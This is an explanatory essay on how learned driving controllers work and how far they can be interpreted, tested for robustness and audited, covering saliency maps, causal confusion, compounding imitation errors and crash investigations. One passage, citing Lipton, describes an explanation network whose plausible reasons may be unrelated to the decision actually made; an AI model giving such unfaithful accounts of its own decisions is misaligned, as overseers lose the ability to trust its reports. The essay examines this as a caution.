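# Interpretability and auditability of autonomous driving systems, and the case for small networks

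## How a learned controller turns camera images into steering

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving without a human driver. Part of it turns sensor measurements into steering, acceleration and braking. Programmers can write that part as explicit rules, or they can use a neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers, and train it by adjusting those numbers on examples of driving. A network trained to produce driving commands is called a learned controller.

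Learned controllers can drive well, but they consist of unlabelled numbers, so an engineer investigating a crash can't look up a rule that explains why the car swerved. Many researchers and safety engineers therefore want evidence of three properties before such a controller goes on the road: that a person can understand how its inner workings produce its output (interpretability), that it keeps driving acceptably when conditions differ from those in its training (robustness), and that an independent party can check what it decided and why (auditability). Researchers in a programme begun at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT claim that very small networks meet these demands better than large ones. The programme's best-known example steers a car with 19 control neurons. Judging their claim requires a rough understanding of what a driving network computes, which a reader can get by following a single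 camera frame through one.

### From pixels to a steering angle

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes a network that is a convenient example because it has the usual parts and steers using one camera behind the windscreen. Each camera frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers for its colour. Kim and Canny first shrink the frame to 80 rows by 160 columns, which leaves 80 × 160 × 3 = 38,400 numbers, with no labels for objects such as lane lines or lorries.

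The unit that does the work is the neuron. An artificial neuron of the ordinary kind takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function f, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed once the car is driving. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer.

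The first layers make up the convolutional head, which compresses the image. Each neuron covers a small window, such as 5 by 5 pixels, and the layer slides it across the whole frame, keeping its weights the same. With suitable weights, the neuron gives a large output wherever a bright stripe meets dark asphalt and a small one elsewhere, so its outputs form a map of where the pattern occurs. Later layers slide their windows over the maps from earlier layers and can respond to combinations, such as two converging stripes. The network learns which patterns to detect during training.

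Kim and Canny's head has five such layers. Three of them move their windows two steps at a time, which halves the height and width of the map each time, and the last layer delivers 64 maps of 10 by 20 cells. The frame is now 12,800 numbers, a third of what came in. (That is still a long list. A control circuit with a handful of neurons needs a head that compresses much harder.)

Sliding one neuron across the image also saves parameters. A 5 by 5 window over three colour values needs 75 weights and a constant, so the 24 neurons of the first layer have 1,824 parameters in total. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every number as input. Kim and Canny attached a stack of these layers to the head to train it. The first had 1,164 neurons, each taking all 12,800 features as input, which required nearly 15 million weights. Neuron counts and parameter counts can therefore give very different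 impressions of a network's size, which matters when a controller is described only by its number of neurons.

One frame does not show whether the car is already turning or starting to drift. The next part, the control circuit, is therefore recurrent: it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every frame and feeds back into itself at the following one. Kim and Canny used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard recurrent network with internal gates that regulate how much of the old state survives. If yₜ stands for the features at frame t and hₜ for the hidden state, the circuit computes

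hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) and ûₜ = G(hₜ, yₜ)

where F and G are again built from weighted sums and ûₜ is the command. In this particular design the previous hidden state also sets an attention weight for each of the 200 cells in the map. The weights add up to one, and each scales the features of its cell before they enter the LSTM.

The command ûₜ is the inverse of the turning radius, rather than a steering angle. A straight road therefore gives zero instead of an infinite radius, and the command does not depend on a particular car's steering gear. A short formula then uses the car's dimensions to convert the command into a steering angle. For a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the network should output 0.02 per metre. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, the front wheels must then turn by about 0.054 radians, or 3 degrees. With a steering ratio of 15, the steering wheel turns by about 46 degrees,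 before a correction for tyre slip at speed.

A person can interpret the camera image that enters the controller and the steering command that comes out. The features and hidden state in between are harder to interpret because they have no assigned meaning. Kim and Canny write that the activations of hidden layers may bear no obvious relation to the function the network computes.

### Learning by imitation

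The parameters come mostly from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded driving. A person drives while the car logs the video, the speed and the steering angle. The training procedure then runs the network on a stretch of video, compares its command with what the driver did, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. It repeats this with the next stretch. Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving, more than 1.2 million frames, and training took less than a day on one graphics processor.

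*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) describes the general method, called behaviour cloning. It searches for a policy, meaning a rule that maps inputs to actions, whose actions deviate least from an expert's on average over the recordings. The expert need not be human. In this paper it was another program, which drove through simulated towns to produce a public dataset of 420,000 frames.

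The method has two recurring weaknesses. First, a network can only copy what its recordings contain. Kim and Canny's recordings came mostly from motorways in clear daylight, with every frame below one metre per second removed, so their network had no examples of standing still. Second, the training error measures only whether the network's command matches the driver's, not what in the image produced the match. If every junction where the recorded drivers slowed down also had a row of trees, a network that responds to the trees would score as well as one that responds to the junction, but it would do worse at a junction without trees.

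Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitating human drivers. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score highly on a reward function, for example for making progress without collisions. The controller doesn't pick up human drivers' habits this way, but it comes to depend on the simulator. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, call the gap between simulated and real driving a foundational problem. They also describe a method between the two, in which training starts from recordings but the model can propose paths other than the one the driver took and gets a score for each.

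### Modular and end-to-end driving

The systems described so far use a single network to turn images into commands. In modular driving, engineers split the task into components. Perception lists the objects around the car, localisation places the car on a map, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Several of these components may themselves be neural networks. The system is still modular because each component passes the next a result in terms that people chose, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking left".

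If a car with a modular system brakes hard on an empty road, an engineer can go through the log to find which module was at fault. Perception may have reported a pedestrian who was not there, or prediction may have expected a real pedestrian on the pavement to step into the road. Both may also have been correct, and the planner too cautious. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn name this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the modular pipeline.

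In end-to-end driving, one trained network, or a chain of networks trained jointly, maps sensor data to a command or a planned path. As Motzkus and Bernhard note, this removes the clear interfaces that allowed engineers to test module by module, and debugging becomes rounds of new data and retraining, guided largely by guesswork. The case for accepting this is practical. According to Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, hand-made rules tend to make driving overly conservative and may need reworking for each new situation, and modular systems are costly to build and maintain.

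Many designs fall between the two. Many end-to-end models output a planned path as a row of points on the road, and a conventional controller steers along it, so a person can at least see where the model was heading. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's model works partly like this. Other models have extra outputs that label the road surface or estimate distances. In an earlier design, which Kim and Canny discuss, a network estimated a few quantities chosen by people, such as the distance to the car in front, and a simple controller steered using only those. Kim and Canny objected that restricting the controller to these quantities may make the steering worse and limits what explanations can describe. Extra outputs avoid this restriction, but the steering may not depend on them. For example, a model can label a cyclist correctly and still brake for some other reason.

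### From ALVINN to the robotaxi fleets

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), from 1989, was by Kim and Canny's account the first attempt at end-to-end driving, in which a neural network steers a vehicle directly from images. In 2016 a team at the chip maker NVIDIA showed that a convolutional network could steer well from a front camera, and Kim and Canny reused its five convolutional layers a year later. Research models have since moved to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. These models combine camera images with navigation commands and score many candidate paths at once, and some include a language model.

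It is hard to tell from outside which of these designs carries paying passengers, because companies have little reason to publish details of their driving systems or training data. A Berg Insight analyst calls these the "main proprietary assets" of the business (quoted in Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) described the modular pipeline as the conventional method and widely used across the industry, but company statements from late 2026 lean towards more learning. In a stock exchange announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese robotaxi operator Pony AI claims that pre-training builds basic driving skill but that only reinforcement learning in simulation gets past the limits of human driving data. This claim covers how Pony trains its driving system, but not whether anyone can read an intermediate result inside it.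 In its own filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), Pony's competitor WeRide advertises a "one-stage end-to-end" system with over 100,000 units delivered, but this product is for consumer cars that still need a driver. Neither filing shows that a robotaxi runs on a single network from camera to steering wheel.

The fleets are easier to count, but estimates differ. The International Energy Agency put the number of robotaxis in the United States and China at 8,000 at the end of 2025, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, while Berg Insight put the worldwide total at only 6,500. In October 2026, DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026) estimated about 12,000 across the two countries, with slightly more in China. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary, had 4,000 of these and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its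 fleet* (2026). Pony AI had 2,768 at the end of September, and WeRide had over 2,300 a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered in Texas for driverless operation in November, but Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

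An easy way to check how well a learned controller drives is an open-loop test, which runs the model on recorded video and compares its commands with what the human driver did. These commands never move the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives the car, in a simulator or on a road, so each command changes what the camera picks up next.

An error that looks tiny in an open-loop test can take the car out of its lane when the model is driving. Suppose that on a straight motorway a model's command is always off by 0.0005 per metre, the curvature of a bend with a radius of two kilometres. In the car from the earlier example, that is about one degree at the steering wheel. An open-loop test records the same small error at every frame, because the next frame always comes from the human's car, which is still in the middle of its lane. If the model drives at 25 metres per second, the car covers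 100 metres in four seconds and, if nothing corrects it, ends up 2.5 metres to one side, in the next lane or on the verge. A good controller would steer back. But a network trained only to copy careful drivers has had few examples of an off-centre car, and an open-loop test never puts the car off centre, so it can't show whether the network would recover.

Open-loop tests can also be too harsh, because they penalize a model for braking a second earlier than the human driver did, even when braking early is safe.

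Kim and Canny tested on recordings, so their finding that attention does not reduce accuracy is an open-loop result. Motzkus and Bernhard also count NAVSIM, a benchmark on which recent end-to-end models do very well, as open-loop. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn had their model drive routes in the widely used driving simulator CARLA, including routes in two towns absent from that experiment's training data. The CARLA score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which starts at 1.0 and falls with every infraction. A car that finishes 90 per cent of its route with a factor of 0.8 scores 72. This score reflects the compounding errors that an open-loop test misses, but only for the streets, weather and road users that the simulator can produce.

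## What interpretability and robustness mean for a driving controller

A closed-loop test shows how well a controller drives on the routes its testers chose. It does not show why the controller drives that way (interpretability) or how well it would drive elsewhere (robustness). A controller can have either property without the other, and both terms have several meanings.

### What it means to understand a model

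Defining interpretability as a person's ability to understand how a model produces its output leaves open what counts as understanding. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the term meant. He distinguished three ways in which a model's workings can be open to a person (simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency) from post-hoc explanation, which someone adds after the model has made its decision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models under Lipton's three headings.

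A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Kim and Canny's steering network falls far short of this standard. Its first layer applies 24 neurons with 75 weights each at 3,200 positions in the image, or 5.76 million multiplications per frame. At one multiplication per second, a person would need 67 days to work through that layer for a single frame, and the camera delivers 20 frames a second. Lipton doesn't say how long is reasonable, but he points out that size matters more than the type of model, so a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By that reasoning, small controllers have an advantage. A person could come much closer to working through a circuit of 19 control neurons, though not the convolutional head that feeds it.

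Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The rule "if the car is more than 30 centimetres left of centre, steer right" meets this condition. A control circuit that receives unlabelled numbers from a convolutional head fails it, no matter how few neurons the circuit has, because Lipton requires the inputs to be meaningful too. He also warns against reading too much into single weights. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

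Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton defines it, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a simple linear model will arrive at one particular solution, even on new data, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Later papers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies it to a model whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person might work through a tiny trained circuit by hand without knowing what a second round of training would produce. Anyone who calls a small controller interpretable therefore needs to say in which sense.

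A post-hoc explanation can be a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases. People also explain their own driving this way, without anyone examining their neurons. The method doesn't reduce accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, but the explanation may not describe what the model did. Lipton gives the example of a game-playing system in which one network chose the actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, supplied the reasons. Training rewarded the second network for imitating those players' explanations, so its reasons could be plausible but unrelated to the first network's choice.

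### Readable models, explained models and published models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sharply distinguishes interpretability from explainability. An interpretable model is one people can follow directly because its designers restricted its form for that purpose. Explainability, as she uses the term, means keeping a black box and building something else to explain it.

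She also says that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. A driving network, by contrast, is too complicated to follow. Even if its developer published the code, the training data and every weight, a reader couldn't tell from those millions of numbers why the car swerved. Publishing code and data lets outsiders rerun a model, but it doesn't make the model interpretable.

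Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She reasons that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then be the same model and the black box would be superfluous. If the explanation matches the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. Even if the two matched on every output, they might work differently. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record, which would be enough to produce similar predictions.

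Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful quantities. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because they exposed errors in the data that the team could then fix.

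She therefore considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Under the stricter rule as stated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she co-wrote, the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Proving that something doesn't exist is very hard, so this would, as the survey acknowledges, keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely.

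Lipton had already made the opposing case in 2016. He wrote that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks, and that a demand for transparency can amount to an institutional bias against new methods. He also doubted that simple models stay readable when they have to perform as well as deep networks, because a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to do so, and those inputs are hard to explain.

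Camera-based driving is a hard test for Rudin's argument because pixels are not meaningful quantities. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she thinks designers can build some forms of it into a vision model without losing accuracy. The evidence from driving is mixed. Kim and Canny report that the earlier design that steered from a few readable quantities lost 40 per cent or more of its control accuracy. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added a training term that pushes the network's feature maps to respond to different, compact regions of the image, and their car committed fewer infractions in simulation. This result is encouraging, but the added term also constrains the network, which may improve driving whether or not anyone can read the maps. The interpretability is also modest, since they measured it largely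 by how well highlighted regions overlapped with reference objects, and nobody could work through the network by hand. Rudin's logical point applies to driving as much as to bail decisions, but her claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy remains unproven for a car that steers from a camera.

### How to make a saliency map

For networks that nobody can read, the usual post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an image are estimated to have influenced the output most. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe a method that engineers at NVIDIA and their co-authors developed to debug steering networks. It uses numbers that the convolutional head has already computed, in these steps:

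1. Run the frame through the head and keep the feature maps from every layer, with negative values set to zero.
2. Average the maps within each layer, cell by cell, to get one map per layer. In Kim and Canny's head, for instance, the 64 deepest maps would become a single map of 10 by 20 cells.
3. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it.
4. Multiply the two maps, cell by cell.
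5. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map, and carry on until the result has the size of the camera image. Then rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

The deep maps are coarse but should contain little that is irrelevant to the steering. Early layers produce sharper maps that respond to almost everything, so multiplying the two keeps fine detail only where the deep layers also respond. Suppose the enlarged deep map is 0.5 over a lane line and 0 over a cloud, while the sharper map is 0.8 on the line and 0.9 along the cloud's edge. The products are 0.4 and 0, so the line stays and the cloud disappears.

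All this takes less computation than running the network itself, so the map can keep up with live video. Bojarski and colleagues also give a mathematical justification. They trace every path from a pixel X up through the layers and define the pixel's true contribution as

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ over paths Π (a·w / (a + b))

where γ(X) is the pixel's value and the product runs over the connections along a path, with a for the activation of the neuron at the end of each connection, w for the connection's weight and b for the neuron's constant. They then prove that their method computes

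φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ over paths Π a

with c a fixed number. The two formulas are similar, but the weights have dropped out of the second. A pixel can therefore get credit because it lies under a strongly active neuron, even if its own connection to that neuron is weak and the neighbouring pixels did the work.

The map also leaves out everything after the head. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) raises this objection for networks with fully connected layers after the convolutions, and it also applies to a recurrent control circuit. If an engineer kept the trained head and replaced the circuit behind it with one that always steers left, VisualBackProp would produce the same map for the same frame. The map shows what the head responded to, which may not be what the steering depended on.

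### Does the highlighted region matter?

Kim and Canny tested for that dependence, starting from the rough map formed by their network's attention weights. To find out which high-attention areas mattered, they scattered 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention was high, and used a clustering algorithm to group the points into blobs. For each blob, they blacked out the pixels inside its outline, ran the network again and measured how much its steering prediction got worse. If covering a blob made no real difference, they dropped it from the map.

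On two of their datasets, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs were spurious. Kim and Canny explain that the attention stage has to pick out everything that might matter, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and that later stages filter these candidates. But anyone who took the raw attention map as the network's reasons would have been wrong about most of the highlighted areas.

Covering part of an image gives better evidence than a coloured map, but it has weaknesses. The training images contained no black polygons on the road, so the command may change because the picture looks odd. The test can also miss parts of the image that affect the command. If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, covering one at a time changes the command little, and both might be missing from the map.

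Some saliency methods hardly depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised them. That network was over 95 per cent accurate on the training images but no better than chance on others. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

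Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change with each pixel, and GradCAM passed. For two other methods, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the plus and minus signs in the map were no longer related to those in the original. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People find such maps convincing because the outlines coincide with the objects they would look at themselves.

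However, whether a method passes depends partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomization with images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed. The paper also points out that the correct saliency map is, in general, unknown. Researchers still use the original check on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does. Adebayo and colleagues don't describe VisualBackProp, so their results don't show that it fails. But its last step multiplies in the sharpest early map, where edges are strongest, so an engineer who relies on it for a driving network would do well to randomize the weights once and see whether the picture changes.

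Even a saliency map that passes every check is open to Rudin's objection that it shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. She shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. In a car, a map could highlight a cyclist whether the network was steering around him or towards him.

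### Noise, attacks and unfamiliar roads

A robust controller has to cope with three kinds of differences from training, in its inputs or its surroundings. Handling one kind well does not guarantee that it will handle the others well.

Sensor noise is random error in the measurements, such as grain in a dark image, a flickering pixel or a jittery speed reading. Because it is random, a tester can add noise of a known strength and measure how much performance falls on average. Kim and Canny smoothed their steering and speed records to reduce noise. Each smoothed value was α times the new measurement plus (1 − α) times the previous smoothed value, and their steering error was lowest at α = 0.05. Smoothing delays the signal, however. With that α and 20 frames a second, a sudden change takes about 0.7 seconds to reach half its size in the smoothed record. The error may also be lower partly because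 a smoother record is easier to predict.

An adversarial perturbation is a change someone designs to make the network fail. Lipton cites the discovery that convolutional networks misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. The tester now looks for the worst case, which is the change δ, no larger than r per pixel, that moves the command f the most.

max |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, where every entry of δ lies between −r and r

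An attack can affect a network far more than random noise of the same size. For example, a single neuron might give a weight of w or −w to each of the n = 38,400 numbers in one of Kim and Canny's frames. If each number shifts by r in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel, and the weighted sum typically moves by r·w·√n, or 196 times r·w. An attacker can match the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, so that nothing cancels and the sum moves by 38,400 times r·w. This is 196 times the effect of the noise, with equally small changes to the individual pixels. A real network is more complicated, but good results with noisy images are still little evidence of robustness to attacks.

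In a distribution shift, the car meets situations that differ from those in its training recordings, even though its sensors work perfectly and nobody interferes. It may drive in snow after training in California, or meet a type of junction that the recordings didn't include. Using a model can also cause a shift. Lipton's example is a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The data supported this because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, these patients would lose the treatment that had made them low-risk. A driving controller causes a shift like this whenever it drives in closed loop.

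### How small errors compound

Once an error has taken the car off centre, where a cloned controller has had little practice, further errors become more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Suppose every time step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 if it isn't. Let J be the expected total over T steps. And let ε be the probability that the cloned controller chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's driving leads to. Then

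J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error of ε = 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the bound on the added cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors didn't compound, each would affect only one step, and the added cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. At 20 frames per second, 100 steps last five seconds. Over ten seconds, the bound rises to 40, while the figure without compounding rises to 0.2. At 50 seconds, the bound equals the number of steps, and from then on it no longer rules anything out.

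*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive reason for the square. In the pessimistic case, a controller never recovers from its first mistake. The probability that this mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. A longer drive therefore has more chances for a first mistake and more steps to lose after it. Summing over t with the numbers above gives an expected loss of about 4.9 steps, roughly half the bound but still nearly fifty times 0.1.

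The bound describes the worst case, and Ross and colleagues show that problems exist in which the added cost really does grow with the square. Ordinary roads are often more forgiving. Their second result makes the difference precise:

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty motorway the expert is back in the middle of the lane within moments, so u is small, and with u = 1 the added cost is at most 0.1. On a mountain road without a barrier, a single wrong action can spoil the rest of the drive, and u may be close to T. Also, ε now has to be the error in the situations that the controller's own driving leads to, which an open-loop test doesn't measure.

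Ross and colleagues designed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to reduce that error. The controller drives, or shares the driving with the expert. The expert then supplies the right action for each situation that came up, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the network on all of it. After several rounds, the data include the off-centre positions that the controller tends to reach. Ross and colleagues tested the method on steering in a racing game, where crashes do no harm, but it is less convenient with a real car and a human expert. The 2020 analysis also proves that even an expert who answers questions throughout can't improve on plain copying in the worst case, so DAgger helps only where recovery is possible.

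### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a company records its training drives on sunny afternoons, along a road where the painted lines are worn and the crash barrier casts a clear shadow parallel to the lane. A network trained on these drives learns to keep a fixed distance from the shadow, and its commands match the human driver's almost perfectly. It does just as well in an open-loop test with recordings from other sunny afternoons, but on a cloudy morning the shadow is missing and the network has no cue for steering.

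A saliency map can help here because it might show a bright band along the shadow, and covering the shadow would confirm that the command depends on it. A person still has to decide whether this is a fault, which isn't always obvious. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied VisualBackProp to another steering network, which highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and, in one scene, the silhouette of a valley. The paper counts the valley among the "informative surroundings". The valley may well indicate where the road is going, but it might also be a spurious cue, like the shadow.

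Researchers call the general problem causal confusion, in which the network mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard in its camera image can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it won't start to brake, because the light only comes on once it has braked. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better despite having less information. Kim and Canny's test would not catch this mistake. Covering the light changes the network's command, so the test would correctly keep the light in the map as an influence on the network, but it can't show that the light never influenced the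 human driver.

The brake light example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. In the tennis-like game Pong, they printed a small symbol on the screen that showed the player's previous action. Networks trained with the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than networks trained without it, but scored worse when they played the game.

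Wang and colleagues compared two driving networks in the realistic video game GTA V. The networks were identical except that one received the car's past positions in addition to the current view.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

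The network with more information performed better on recordings but drove worse. The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, so the exact ratios mean little. De Haan and colleagues take the reversal as strong evidence of causal confusion, although the experiment doesn't identify the misleading cue. The most likely cue is the car's own recent motion. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network can predict their actions very well by repeating the last one, but it would drive very badly that way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. It matters for recurrent control circuits of any size, because the hidden state carries this kind of information from one frame to the next.

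De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which factors the controller needs. They split the observation into separate factors, train one network to act with any subset of them, and compare its scores when it tries different subsets in the task. In Pong the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol. It worked less well when they deliberately mixed the factors together, so it depends on disentanglement, meaning that each number stands for one distinct thing. They acknowledge that they validated it only in fairly simple, artificial settings. A car can't be allowed to try out wrong ideas on a public road to see how it scores. More recent work looks for safer hints about what matters. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses recordings of where the human was looking, and still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

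### Readable but fragile, reliable but unreadable

Interpretability wouldn't have prevented the shadow-follower's failure, but it could have let someone predict it. The same is true of a simple rule: find the brightest line on the right-hand side of the image and stay 1.5 metres to the left of it. The rule is simulatable and decomposable, and it needs no saliency map. It is about as interpretable as a controller can be, but it isn't robust. In heavy rain at night, the brightest line may be the reflection of a street lamp on wet asphalt, and the car would follow it. A careful engineer could have predicted this without a road test, by reading the rule and considering what might be brightest in the rain. Similarly, in Rudin's work on the electricity grid, her team could see what to fix because they could read the models.

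A network with millions of parameters might drive for years in all weathers with hardly a mistake, even though nobody can read it. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it, and interpretability would serve no purpose. People already extend this kind of trust to taxi drivers, whose brains are not simulatable either. But a good record covers only the conditions in which the network earned it. If the network relied on something like the shadow, and that thing was present on every road so far, the record would look the same. Passengers could reasonably prefer this network to the printed rule, and I expect most engineers would too, but they would be relying on the next road resembling the previous ones. After a crash, they would also want to establish what the network had decided and on what evidence, which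 an outsider can do only if the network is auditable.

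## What makes a driving decision auditable

An independent party needs retained evidence to check what a controller decided and why, and a stated criterion to judge the decision by. No standard gives an agreed list of everything such an audit requires. The five conditions below are a synthesis of crash investigations and certification research, and others might divide them differently.

### Five conditions

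To audit a driving decision, investigators first need a record of the sensor inputs, the exact software version and the output. Without the inputs, they can't tell whether a car failed to detect a cyclist or detected him and failed to brake. The version matters because developers keep changing the software. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its software from September of that year and reported that the newer version would have braked in time. An investigator with access only to that version would have concluded that the car could handle the situation. The *Vehicle Automation Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identifies the version in the crashed car as 2018.071.3p1.

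Second, an investigator has to be able to replay the decision by running the same software on the same inputs. The investigator can then change one thing, such as the brightness of the image, and see whether the decision changes. Without a replay, any claim about what the car would have done in slightly different circumstances is a guess. A recurrent control circuit's command depends on both the current camera frame and the hidden state left over from earlier frames, so the recorder has to store that state or start early enough before a crash for a replay to rebuild it.

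A replay can reproduce a mistake without explaining it, so an audit must also identify which component and input caused the decision, so that engineers know what to repair. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The recorded exchange shows that a person gave a wrong answer, whereas a bystander might have blamed the car's image recognition. Engineers would still want to know why the software relied on that answer while the stop arms were out.

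The fourth condition is a criterion for judging the decision. Later that month, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car did well by that comparison, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off times. A cautious driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower than 17 mph. Waymo and its critics could therefore agree on every number in the log but disagree about whether the car was going too fast before it braked.

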